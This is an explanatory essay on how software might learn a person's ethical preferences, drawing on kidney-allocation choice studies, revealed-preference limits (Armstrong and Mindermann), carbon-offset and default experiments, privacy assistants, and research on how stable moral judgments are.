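Suppose the group's average weight for certification is 2, with a spread of 1. Aurora has given only a few answers, which suggest a weight of 5 with an uncertainty of 2. The pooled weight is (2 + 1.25)/1.25 = 2.6. With a price weight of −0.5 per euro, her answers alone suggest that she would pay up to 10 euros for certification, but the pooled weight gives a limit of 5.20 euros.

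This correction is usually right, because a weight of 5 is rare in this group and most people whose first few answers point to 5 have a lower weight and answered that way by chance. If Aurora is one of the few whose weight is 5, the model will underestimate it until she has answered many more questions. Cutting the uncertainty from 2 to 0.5 takes about sixteen times as many answers, and the pooled weight then rises to 4.4, or 8.80 euros. If she began with eight answers, as in the test by Kim and colleagues, she would need about 128.

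Kim and colleagues report accuracy averaged over people, and an average can improve while predictions for unusual people get worse. But the formula does show how much of a person's pooled weight comes from their own answers. In the example, Aurora's answers supply only a fifth of the pooled weight at first, and four fifths after 128 answers. Software could store that share next to each weight and decline to act in her name on weights that come mostly from other people's answers.

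### How people choose between two patients

More answers help only if people decide by adding up weighted features. To find out whether they do, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the public in the United States. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that sets rules for allocating kidneys. They said which facts about a patient should matter, then chose between two patients three times, explaining each choice aloud. The descriptions covered years of life gained, dependents, obesity, working hours, years on the waiting list and serious crimes. The interviewer built the first pair from two features the participant had called relevant, with each feature favouring a different patient. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from earlier research, in which many people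 changed their answers when they saw the same pair again. The participants split 14 to 6 on one of these pairs and 12 to 8 on the other.

Ten of the 20 people used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before using it. One considered only whether a patient had any dependents, because the suffering of one child who loses a parent and that of two both seemed enormous to her. The standard formula uses only the difference between the two patients, so it has to treat one dependent against none the same as two against one, since both are a difference of 1.

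Others made the importance of one feature depend on another. Two participants thought that dependents mattered only if they, or the patient, were young. No fixed weight for dependents can represent these people's views. Several participants first compared years of life gained and considered the next feature only if the difference was small. Some added up points, much as the model assumes.

During the interview, four participants changed their minds about whether a factor mattered. One had said that working hours should be irrelevant, but then found himself using them as a sign of how well the patient would live after the operation. Six expressed uncertainty or lacked confidence in their judgements.

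When Keswani and colleagues showed participants five descriptions of how people decide, many chose "assign weights and add them up" as the closest to their own method, though they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. This somewhat supports the standard model as a rough picture that people recognise. The evidence against the model is also limited, because a study of twenty people can show that thresholds and interactions occur, but not how common they are. People's accounts of their reasoning may not match how they actually decided, and some participants confused their own method with the one they would recommend as hospital policy.

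### Learning rules in place of weights

A program can also look for thresholds directly. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) models each decision in two stages. In the first, the person "edits" each feature, for instance by ignoring it, applying a threshold or giving each additional year less credit than the last. In the second, she combines the edited features, usually by adding them up. The software learns a separate editing rule for each feature and each person, and one feature may change the rule for another.

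The study tested this on kidney choices by 55 real people and five simulated people who followed known rules. For each person, the software learned from 70% of the choices and predicted the rest.

| Model | 15 people, four features | 40 people, five features | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted features (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Learned editing rules, then a sum | 90% | 90% | 89% |

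For the real people, the rules predicted no better than plain weights, or at best one percentage point better, which is far less than the variation in the results. The rules were more accurate for the simulated people, who certainly had thresholds. Many real people may not use strong thresholds, or ordinary weights may approximate thresholds closely enough on questions like those in the test. The second explanation would be a problem for anyone who wants to use the weights elsewhere, because two models with similar predictions on the tested range can have very different predictions outside it, as the two sets of weights for Marta did.

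The rules are clearly easier to read than plain weights. For one participant, the software found that having any dependents counted for much more than how many there were, and that years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The rules correctly predicted 78% of her choices, compared with 76% for plain weights. That difference is too small to matter, but she could read the rules and say whether they were her own, which is much harder to do with weights.

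Editing rules could even describe Marta's preferences. Suppose certification adds 10 points to a shirt's score and a price of p euros subtracts 5p/(p + 10). The subtraction grows with the price but never reaches 5, so a certified shirt always beats an uncertified one, and Marta still prefers the cheaper of two certified shirts. But to learn the right curve, the software would need comparisons that include some expensive shirts.

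### Answers that one comparison can't hold

Some preferences apply to a series of choices as a whole. Suppose Aurora wants to give 5 euros to charity each month and likes flood relief slightly better than literacy classes. Whenever she has to choose between the two, she picks flood relief. Software that learned from those answers would send all 60 euros a year to flood relief, although she would like both to get something.

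Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call such priorities inseparable, because how they apply to one case depends on what happens in others. Their main examples are proportionality and equal treatment. They prove that the most strongly inseparable priorities cannot be detected from separate comparisons, however many a person answers. A designer can sometimes solve this by adding a feature such as "already given to flood relief this year", but only after someone has told her that it matters. It would be easier to ask Aurora directly how she wants the money spread over the year.

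Flanigan and Si also criticise forcing people to answer. If two of a person's priorities conflict strongly, she may pick an option arbitrarily, and the software will record a preference she doesn't have. Marta may be in a similar position when the certified shirt costs 100 euros more, since she would really buy neither shirt. In simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. This makes sense because indecision indicates that the two options are close or in conflict, which a forced answer conceals. Hesitation may be a weaker sign of the same thing, since visitors to the Moral Machine took longer over dilemmas where the model of Kim and colleagues gave both answers similar odds.

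### Choosing the next question

Software can save time by choosing the comparisons likely to reveal the most, a strategy called active learning. If it already estimates that Aurora switches at about 4 euros, asking about a premium near 4 euros is more informative than asking about 1 euro, because Aurora's answer is harder to predict.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* compares two versions of this strategy with random questioning in simulations. One version asks about the pair closest to its current dividing line between the two answers. The other, which is Bayesian, keeps track of many possible sets of weights and asks the question whose answer is expected to narrow them down most. The simulated people weighed 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 questions. As long as their weights stayed the same, both versions learned faster than random questioning.

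The researchers then changed the simulated people's weights partway through. With five features, the Bayesian version recovered well and often outperformed random questioning again within 10 or 20 questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both versions often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. Both had selected their earlier questions to pin down the old weights, and those answers still skewed their estimates, while random questions covered the whole range.

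The Bayesian version kept its advantage even at high levels of noise when people had fixed weights but sometimes made mistakes on close calls. The advantage almost disappeared when the weights themselves varied from one question to the next. When people followed if-then rules and had only a few features to consider, both versions did about as well as random questions or worse.

The kidney interviews suggest that real people often meet these unfavourable conditions, since half the participants transformed features and a fifth changed their minds within one conversation. Real changes of mind may still be milder than the simulated changes, which redrew every weight. A cautious designer could make every third or fourth question random and give recent answers more weight than old ones. For Marta, though, chosen questions would probably work better than random ones about small premiums. Each time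 she picked the certified shirt, the software would raise its estimate of her switching point and ask about a larger premium, until it reached the highest price the designer allowed.

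## What does a person's behaviour reveal about their ethics?

Each pairwise comparison is about a shirt that Marta isn't really buying. Her receipts show what she did with her own money, and software can read them without asking her anything. This is the appeal of revealed preference, which the economist Paul Samuelson developed in the 1930s and 1940s so that economists could work from purchases instead of guessing what went on in buyers' minds. Marta can say that she cares about factory workers without spending anything. But if she pays 30 euros for a certified shirt when a similar uncertified one costs 20, then certification, or something that comes with it, is worth at least 10 euros to her.

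By the same logic, if a traveller leaves the 5-euro carbon-offset box empty, ticking it must be worth less than 5 euros to her. Even if that is true, the software may learn very little about her ethics from it.

### Five reasons for an empty box

Suppose Elena has made twenty train journeys and has never ticked the box. At least five explanations fit her record.

| Why Elena leaves the box empty | What might get her to tick it |
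|---|---|
| She doesn't care about the climate | Nothing to do with the climate |
| She doubts that offsets work | Good evidence that this one does |
| She books in a hurry | Deciding once, in advance, for all her trips |
| She is short of money | A lower price, or an employer who pays |
| The page is confusing and she has never noticed the box | A clearer page |

Elena may leave a carbon offset box unticked because she doubts that offsets work, in which case she may care more about the climate than most people who tick it. Or she may never have noticed the box, and so hasn't made a choice. Software meant to act on her ethics should treat these cases differently.

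Each explanation predicts twenty empty boxes, so the record doesn't change their relative odds. Even if the predictions differed slightly, the record would help only a little. Suppose a hurried traveller who cares about the climate would still tick the box on one trip in twenty. The chance that she leaves it empty twenty times in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, compared with 100% for someone who doesn't care. Twenty empty boxes would then raise the odds of indifference over haste by a factor of less than three.

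Data from two hundred journeys would distinguish these two explanations well, but only on the assumption that a caring traveller sometimes ticks the box. If Elena is always in a hurry, no number of journeys will distinguish them.

### Many motives for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They describe a person with two unknowns. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a score for how much she wants it. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all her biases, bad habits and lapses of attention. Her policy π is the full list of what she would do in every situation. Then

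p(R) = π

Software can observe at most a person's policy π, which is what they would do in each situation. From π it has to infer their reward function R, which represents what they want, and their planner p, which turns R into π. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns one into the other, because a planner can ignore R and always produce π. So even if the software knew everything about how a person behaves, that behaviour would be compatible with their wanting anything.

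Three extreme pairs of planner and reward function fit any person's behaviour. In the table, R_π is a reward function that gives 1 point to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and p_g is a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

| Pair | What it implies about Elena |
|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | She wants nothing, and leaves boxes empty out of pure reflex |
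| (p_g, R_π) | She wants exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | She wants the opposite of what she does, and gets it wrong every time |

All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so software that only imitates Elena can leave the box empty, as she does, without choosing between them. But software that is supposed to carry out what she wants has to choose, because two of them call for an empty box and the last calls for a tick.

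Most people would dismiss the last pair as absurd, and might expect software to do so by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Any pair that fits Elena contains enough information to work out π, since one only has to apply p to R. Each extreme pair, in turn, takes only a few extra lines of code to build from π. Therefore

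K(extreme pair) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + c

where c is a small constant. No explanation can be much simpler than the absurd ones. Reversing the signs of both p and R also adds hardly any length, so simplicity can't distinguish a woman who wants to protect the climate, but is too hurried to do it, from one who wants to harm the climate and bungles it in the mirror-image way.

The explanation Elena's friends would give, that she cares but is always rushing, is probably longer than the extreme ones because it has to specify how strongly haste affects her and in which situations. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes what that person will pay. A full account of the bias would have to include the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann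 argue that this kind of explanation is longer, but they don't prove it. The result also depends on writing the programs in a reasonable language, since someone could invent a language in which the friends' explanation is a single character.

### What one has to assume

People guess what others want all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. Software needs such assumptions too, and each method for inferring preferences from behaviour supplies different ones.

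The usual choice is noisy rationality, in which a person takes each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value to her. The standard formula for pairwise comparisons is a special case. Noisy rationality assumes that mistakes are random and that serious ones are rare. If Elena even slightly preferred to pay, each empty box would have a probability below 50% under this model, and twenty in a row would have a probability below one in a million. The model would therefore imply that she prefers not to pay. But she hurries on every trip, so her mistakes aren't random. Using the model means attributing the effect of her haste to a preference, with more certainty after each trip.

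A designer can also model particular biases, as Owain Evans and colleagues did for people who give too much weight to the near future. Their programs estimate the bias and the preferences together. This works better than treating every error as noise, but only for biases the designer has thought of. A looser method assumes that a person's behaviour is close to noisy rationality and lets the program learn how it differs.

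Combining behaviour with words seems more promising for a carbon box. If Elena says she would pay if she weren't always rushing, haste becomes a much more likely explanation than indifference. But speaking is also behaviour, so the theorem covers it. A perverse enough planner could make her say the opposite of what she wants. Using her remark as evidence means assuming she is sincere and knows her own motives. This is usually a fair assumption, but less safe when one answer makes her look better than the others.

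*The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an online essay on the same difficulty, asks how we could work out what a person wants even if we had a complete table of what they would do. A reader replied that software should work from preferences that people state. When its models of a person's morality conflict, it should ask her, if possible before the decision becomes urgent. For Elena this would take one question, and observing twenty more journeys might not provide the same information.

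### Changing the box

A website can test some explanations of its customers' choices by varying what it offers them. *Willingness to Pay for Carbon Mitigation* (Rodemeier, 2025) reports an experiment with a large German online supermarket in February 2020. Customers could tick a box in their shopping basket to offset the average emissions of a delivery, 2.4 kg of CO2, for 24 cents. The site randomly gave some customers a lower price and others a larger offset for the same money. The supermarket paid the difference in each case, but told only some customers about it. The experiment covered about 255,000 visitors, who didn't know they were taking part.

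The table shows what share of buyers ticked the box.

| Offer | Supermarket's contribution not mentioned | Supermarket's contribution mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 kg for 24 cents (no contribution) | 13.5% | – |
| 2.4 kg for 12 cents | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| 2.4 kg for 6 cents | 15.7% | 18.5% |
| 4.8 kg for 24 cents | 12.8% | 15.0% |
| 9.6 kg for 24 cents | 13.3% | 16.4% |

Customers who bought the offset seem to have paid for what economists call warm glow, the satisfaction of having given something. At the original price of 100 euros a tonne, 13.5% of customers bought it. If their choices revealed how much they value carbon, quadrupling the carbon for the same price should have brought in everyone who values a tonne at between 25 and 100 euros. It brought in no additional buyers when the site didn't mention the supermarket's contribution. Rodemeier estimates that these customers would pay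 about nothing for the carbon itself.

Customers who knew about the contribution did respond to the amount of carbon, and their responses imply a price for it. Cutting the cost by 18 cents raised take-up by 5 percentage points, or 0.28 points for each cent. Adding 7.2 kg raised take-up by about 3 points, or 0.42 points for each kilogram. Adding a kilogram therefore had the same effect as a discount of about 1.5 cents, or about 15 euros a tonne. Rodemeier's own estimate, based on all the groups, is 16 euros a tonne.

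So the same box implies a value of zero or 16 euros a tonne, depending on a line of text about who else is paying. Fairness may explain part of the difference, since in a later survey the most common view was that the company should pay half. Customers may also not have noticed the number of kilograms or known what it meant. People who came back and saw a different amount did begin to respond to it, though the evidence for this was borderline. Rodemeier combined these results in a model and estimated the value at 13 euros a tonne. The model assumes that customers ignore the amount the first time they see it and notice it when it changes. This assumption about p is plausible, but the estimate of R depends on it.

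The experiment measures groups, so it wouldn't tell Elena's software which explanation applies to her. But the software could use the same method by looking for trips on which the box was cheaper, the page was clearer or her employer was paying. If she made the same choice on those trips as on the others, that would rule out some of the explanations in the table.

### Saying and doing

A few months later, the supermarket's customers said in a survey that they would pay an average of 57 cents to offset 2.4 kg, or 238 euros a tonne. That average excludes the highest tenth of the answers, yet it is about fifteen times the highest estimate from real purchases. The survey was anonymous, so Rodemeier couldn't match the answers to the purchases. People may have exaggerated, or customers who care about the climate may have been more likely to reply. He notes that a survey would mislead a company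 or a government in either case, but the reason matters for a personal profile. If people exaggerate, the software should discount what Elena says, but if the survey attracted unusually green customers, their answers may have been honest.

Air passengers also pay little for carbon offsets. Berger, Kilchenmann and colleagues (2022), in *Willingness-to-pay for carbon dioxide offsets*, studied bookings with a European airline. According to the online magazine InsideHook, only 4.46% of the 63,520 bookings made between August 2019 and October 2020 included an offset. The median willingness to pay was zero and the mean was about 1 euro a tonne. Skift (2022), a travel news site, compared this with the more than 90 euros a tonne that polluters were paying in the EU's carbon market in December 2021.

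These figures show that voluntary payments cover very little of the harm from flying. They are weaker evidence that 95% of passengers don't care, because all five explanations for Elena's empty boxes could also apply to those passengers. Some may also think a voluntary box is the wrong solution. Francisco Schlöder, who co-wrote the study, said in a University of Bern press release that cooperation on climate protection needs political rules, new social norms and clever regulation. A passenger who agrees with him might vote for a compulsory charge but never tick a voluntary box. In Rodemeier's survey, people who said they would pay more for offsets were also more likely to vote for a carbon tax.

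The gap doesn't always come from people making themselves look generous. In an experiment reported in 2018 by the psychologist Dries Bostyn and his colleagues, participants could let five mice receive a painful electric shock or press a button to send the shock to one other mouse. The participants didn't know that the shock was fake. People who only imagined the situation were about twice as likely not to press the button as people who had the cages in front of them. Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas also didn't predict what they did with the mice, but did predict some of what they thought and felt while deciding.

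The experiment shows that people's answers differ from their acts, which is a problem for questionnaires like the EXOSOUL one. But the acts aren't necessarily a better guide to a person's ethics. Someone may regret pressing the button under pressure, or may have thought more carefully when declining to press it on paper. Whether answers or acts should count depends on whether the software is meant to do what people would do or what they think is right.

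### Defaults and deceptive design

A record of a person's choices also depends on which option they get by doing nothing. Felix Ebeling and Sebastian Lotz tested this in 2015 on the website of a German electricity supplier, where customers could choose slightly more expensive green power. About 7% of those who bought a contract chose green power when its box started empty, compared with about 69% when it started ticked.

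Because the website assigned the boxes at random, the two groups should have had similar preferences. If nobody deliberately did the opposite of the default, about 7% of customers wanted green power enough to tick a box for it, 31% disliked it enough to remove a tick, and the other 62% kept the default. Suppose software finds green power in a customer's records. If her box started empty, she must have ticked it, but if it started ticked, the chance that she would have ticked an empty one is only 7 in 69, or about 10%. The same contract is therefore much stronger evidence that she wanted green power if her box started empty.

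Defaults probably matter most for the small choices that Aurora would want to delegate. In *Large but diminishing effects of climate action nudges under rising costs*, Berger, Kilchenmann and colleagues (2022) found that nudges had large effects that shrank as costs rose, so a default might settle a 5-euro choice but not a 500-euro one.

Companies use deceptive design to steer people towards what the company wants. Midas Nouwens and colleagues found in 2020 that removing the button for refusing cookies from the first page of a banner raised consent by more than 20 percentage points. Software that learned from those clicks would infer that its owner likes being tracked. It would then consent for her on other sites, including those that offer a fair choice.

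EU consumer law doesn't let sellers charge for extras through pre-ticked boxes. Aurora's carbon box should therefore start empty, so a tick is a fairly good sign that she wanted to pay, but an empty box is a poor sign that she didn't. Even a tick may come from pressure if the alternative is a button marked "No, I don't care about the planet". Software could partly correct for this by recording how the page looked as well as what she did, and by giving more weight to choices that go against the default. It would have much less evidence to use, but her profile would be less influenced by the website's design.

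### What phone permissions can teach

Researchers have tested these ideas most thoroughly on privacy, where people face hundreds of small choices and hardly anyone has time for them. In early work, Alan Westin, an American legal scholar, used answers to a few general statements to divide the public by attitude into privacy fundamentalists, pragmatists and the unconcerned. In 2014, Allison Woodruff and colleagues surveyed 884 people and found no correlation between these groups and what people said they would do in particular situations. The EXOSOUL researchers were similarly disappointed by their "virtuous" and "opportunist" clusters.

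People who say they value privacy often give their data away for very little, which researchers call the privacy paradox. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that this doesn't contradict what they say or show that they don't value privacy, because the attitude is general while the behaviour concerns one risk in one context. A woman who gives a shop her email address for a discount has shown only what she thinks of that shop's emails. People may also not know what they are agreeing to.

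Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015), in *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, gave phone users a tool for controlling what their apps could access. After a week, the users began to receive messages about how often apps were using their data. In response, 95% reviewed their permissions and 58% restricted some of them further. This suggests that their earlier settings were partly a result of not knowing how often apps used their data.

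Liu, Andersen and colleagues built a privacy assistant on this finding in *Follow My Recommendations* (2016). Their earlier draft, *To Deny, or Not to Deny* (2016), details the assistant's four-step design.

1. Eighty-four Android users adjusted their permissions for two weeks, with a daily message in the second week about what their apps were doing. The researchers wanted to learn from informed choices, not from settings that people had never looked at.
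2. A program grouped users with similar settings, taking account of the type of app, the permission and the purpose. It found seven profiles. One permissive profile contained 67 of the 84 people, and the strictest contained two.
3. Each new user answered up to five yes-or-no questions about apps on their own phone, which assigned them to a profile.
4. The assistant then listed permissions that the user might want to deny. The user could accept the whole list, change parts of it or reject it.

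The program predicted users' settings better when it used their profiles. Its score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 74% to 90%, though most people fell into a single group.

In the published field study of 72 people, users adopted 78.7% of the recommendations. Although they kept getting daily messages encouraging them to reconsider, they later changed only 5.1% of the settings they had adopted. No study of ethical preferences is nearly as realistic, since participants in this one used their own phones and lived with the results.

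Still, accepting a recommendation doesn't necessarily reveal a preference. The list had every permission set to "deny", and users needed an extra tap to keep one, so accepting was easier. In the draft, which reported on a smaller group, 7 of the 16 people who saw any recommendations accepted them all. Five of the seven said the recommendations matched their preferences, and five said they trusted the assistant (they could give both reasons), which could also lead them to accept mistakes.

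The study also didn't compare personal recommendations with generic ones. The control group got no recommendations, so nobody knows how many users would have accepted a list of sensible denials that was the same for everyone. Researchers could find out by giving some users recommendations meant for a different profile. If users accepted 79% of the recommendations for their own profile and 75% of those for another, matching recommendations to profiles would have made very little difference.

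The acceptance rate also leaves out denials that the assistant failed to recommend. In the draft, users accepted 123 recommendations and denied another 85 permissions on their own that day, so the assistant had recommended only 59% of the denials they wanted. Thirteen of the 29 people who used it received no recommendations.

The evidence on satisfaction is mixed. The draft found no significant difference at the end of the study between how comfortable people with and without the assistant were with their settings. *It's Automatic* (Spice, 2016), a university press release about the larger study, reported that the 49 people who had used the assistant were more comfortable than the 23 who hadn't. It also suggested that such an assistant might eventually make many decisions automatically. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon have since worked on assistants for the sensors and smart devices around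 people. SoS-VO's *How Much Control Are People Willing to Grant to a Personal Privacy Assistant?* describes their interviews with people about how much autonomy they would give such an assistant. Phone makers have adopted cruder rules that need no profile. For example, Android withdraws permissions from apps that a person hasn't opened for months.

The low rate of later changes is better evidence than the initial acceptance, because users had a reminder and an easy way to reverse a setting. But users often notice when an app is wrongly denied a permission, because a map can't find their location or a messaging app stops sending messages. Several participants rejected recommendations or restored permissions for such reasons. By contrast, if Aurora's assistant wrongly leaves the carbon box empty, her train journey is unaffected, so nothing would prompt her to reverse the decision.

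## What if a person answers the same question differently?

Suppose the software asks Aurora on Monday whether to add the 5-euro carbon contribution to a ticket, and she says yes. On Thursday it asks again and she says no. The price, the scheme and the person paying are the same on both days, so no change in the facts explains why her answer changed. The software has two declared preferences that require opposite actions.

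People tend to see changing one's answer as a fault on moral questions but not in matters of taste. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, point out that nobody minds if a diner orders pasta one day and pizza the next. But someone who condemned capital punishment one day and accepted it the next, without learning anything new, would seem inconsistent. In experiments, though, people reverse their moral judgments like this fairly often.

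### The same patients for two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for a second. In each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional kidney patients and chose who should get the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repeats harder to notice. They intended three of the six pairs to be easy and three to divide opinion. Many people dropped out, so the results cover only those who answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

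In these studies, response stability is the percentage of times a participant gave their most common answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten scores 80%, and the lowest possible score is 50%.

In the second study, stability averaged 99.0% to 99.6% for the easy pairs and 85.8% to 87.9% for the controversial ones. In one controversial pair, one patient is underweight, would gain 10 years of life, has an elderly dependent and has waited five years. The other is obese, would gain 20 years, has no dependents, has waited three years and could work twice as many hours. In the first study, only one pair really split the participants, and its stability was 89.7%. According to the paper's abstract, people changed their answers to controversial cases 10–18% of the time, but the figures for the four controversial pairs across the two studies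 give 10–14%. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer to any of the six pairs.

Accidental choices explain little of this. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause either, because leaving out quick answers didn't raise stability. In the controversial cases, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For the pair described above, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for the usual choice. The number of differences between the patients also mattered little, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five features.

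Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's weights with the standard weighted-features model and found that the best predictor of stability was the gap between the two patients' scores. Answers were less stable when the scores were closer (a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap). This is somewhat circular, because the estimates included the repeated pairs, and changing an answer to a pair pulls its two scores together. But a later and larger study found the same link when it estimated the weights only from pairs that weren't repeated. This complicates active learning, which deliberately asks about close choices, where answers are less stable.

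Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decide. They fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, then used the models to predict the choice for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions gave the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. The researchers also simulated a decision-maker that always applied the same list of rules. Models fitted to its answers from different sessions gave the same prediction for 88.6% of pairs. The researchers took the gap between 88.6% and 79.6% as evidence that people change their way of deciding from session to session.

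That may be right, but the simulated decision-maker never wavers. A person with fixed weights who wavered on close calls would also have fallen short of 88.6%, because each session's model would have learned from slightly different answers. People agreed with themselves only six points more than with each other, but this is less alarming than it looks. Each model in the same-person comparison used a single session, while each model in the between-person comparison used all of a person's sessions, and models with less data tend to disagree more.

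### How well could a perfect profile predict?

Unstable answers limit how well any profile can predict. Suppose Aurora gives her usual answer to a hard question with probability s, and each answer is independent of the others. Two answers match if both are her usual one or neither is, so

chance that two occasions agree = s² + (1 − s)²

With s = 0.86, roughly the level in the controversial kidney cases, a profile that stores a single answer will predict her next one correctly 76% of the time. A profile that stored her usual answer would be right 86% of the time. Asking more than once and storing the majority answer brings the software closer to that maximum.

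| Times the software asks | Chance that the majority answer is her usual one | Chance of predicting her next answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 76% |
| 3 | 95% | 82% |
| 5 | 98% | 84% |
| No limit | 100% | 86% |

These figures depend on the assumptions. If Aurora remembers Monday's answer and repeats it, her answers will agree more often, but the software will learn little from the second. If she changes her mind, s changes. The calculation also applies an average to everyone. If half of all people always gave the same answer and the other half gave their usual answer 72% of the time, the average would still be 86%. Answers from two occasions would then agree about 80% of the time, and the ceiling would be 100% for one half and 72% for the other.

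The true ceiling is probably a little lower than measured stability suggests, because researchers infer a person's usual answer from the same answers they then score. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average, not 50%. But software could beat the ceiling if it accounted for what makes Aurora depart from her usual answer, for instance if she refuses whenever she books late at night.

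The ceiling also affects how we should judge existing models. In Cousins and colleagues' work, models predicted about 90% of real people's kidney choices. In Boerstler's second study, stability across all six repeated pairs averaged 93%. The studies used different questions, but the comparison suggests that a good part of the models' remaining 10% error may be unavoidable for any model of a person's usual choices.

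### Trolley cases a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people to rate six dilemmas in which an agent can sacrifice one person to save five. Participants used a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", and rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. On average, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, ranging from 8% in a case about organ transplants to 20% in a case about gas. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. Ratings that crossed it moved by 3.6 points on average, so most of these changes weren't small shifts around the middle. More than half of the participants (54%) reversed at least one judgement.

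This 14% comes from comparing one occasion with another, while the similar figure for the kidney cases comes from comparing each answer with the person's usual one. If people give their usual answer 86% of the time, their answers on two occasions should differ 24% of the time. A 14% difference corresponds to giving the usual answer about 92% of the time. By this measure, people were steadier about the dilemmas than about the controversial kidney cases, though the calculation ignores ratings at the midpoint.

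Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that people's judgments of dilemmas were about as stable as their judgments of the statements in two questionnaires, one based on moral foundations theory and the other on morality as cooperation. More familiar moral questions may therefore not get steadier answers than far-fetched trolley cases.

### Order, wording and language

Sometimes an answer changes because of how the software presents the question. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of moral cases affected professional philosophers' answers about as much as other people's. In their follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they tried to eliminate the effect, testing 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields.

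One case involved diverting a runaway boxcar from five people onto a track where it would kill one. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), respondents rated this 3.2 on average (slightly good) if they saw it first, but 4.2 (slightly bad) if they had just judged a case in which someone pushes or drops a person into the boxcar's path. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave the two cases the same rating when the diversion came first, and 56% did when it came second.

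Wording had an even larger effect. Respondents chose between two options for handling a disaster expected to kill, for example, 800 people. One would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and otherwise saved nobody. When the wording gave the number of people who would die, 79% of the philosophers took the gamble, compared with 32% when it gave the number who would be saved under the same options. Other academics showed a similar gap (83% against 43%).

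Half of the respondents had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but order and wording affected them just as much. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion, so it may not be enough for Aurora to say that her view is settled. Later studies have confirmed the order effects in philosophers, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous.

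One can defend the respondents on the grounds that "200 people will be saved" might mean at least 200, which would make the safe option better under that wording. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same pattern should then have appeared in the second case each respondent saw. Instead, answers to the second case were closer to an even split, apparently because people carried something over from the first.

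These comparisons are between groups, since different people saw different versions of the first case, but they still set limits on how many individuals would change their answers. The gap between 79% and 32% means that at least 47% of the philosophers would have answered differently if the wording had changed. The figure could be as high as 89% if some would have changed in the opposite direction. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparisons between groups can't show the extent of the problem on their own. They tested four types of framing effect by giving the same people different wordings, and concluded that their results strengthened the case that some moral judgements are unreliable.

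The language of the question seems to matter less. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014) reported that people judge a dilemma systematically differently in a foreign language, so Aurora's answers might change if she books a German train in German. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) found in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* that a foreign language made people more willing to push someone off a footbridge to save five others, but not more willing to divert a trolley. Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf (2021) got inconsistent results from two preregistered studies in *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?* According to the review *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a meta-analysis found an effect only in cases involving direct contact with the victim, and it was below the usual threshold for a small effect.

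Question order is probably the greater risk for Aurora's software. If it asks her about the carbon box right after a question about flooded homes on Monday, but right after one about her rent on Thursday, the different order may have changed her answer. The kidney studies reshuffled the cases and features each time, so order may also explain some of the instability they measured.

### What a changed answer means

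Even when the presentation stays the same, Aurora's yes and no could come about in at least four ways.

| What happened | What she might say if she saw both answers | What further answers would look like |
|---|---|---|
| She made a slip | "I tapped the wrong button" | Nearly all the same |
| She is nearly indifferent | "Either is fine" | Mixed, but a slightly lower price would settle it |
| She faces a real dilemma | "I can't decide, and it bothers me" | Mixed, even at a slightly lower price |
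| She changed her mind | "I now think the railway should pay" | No from Thursday on |

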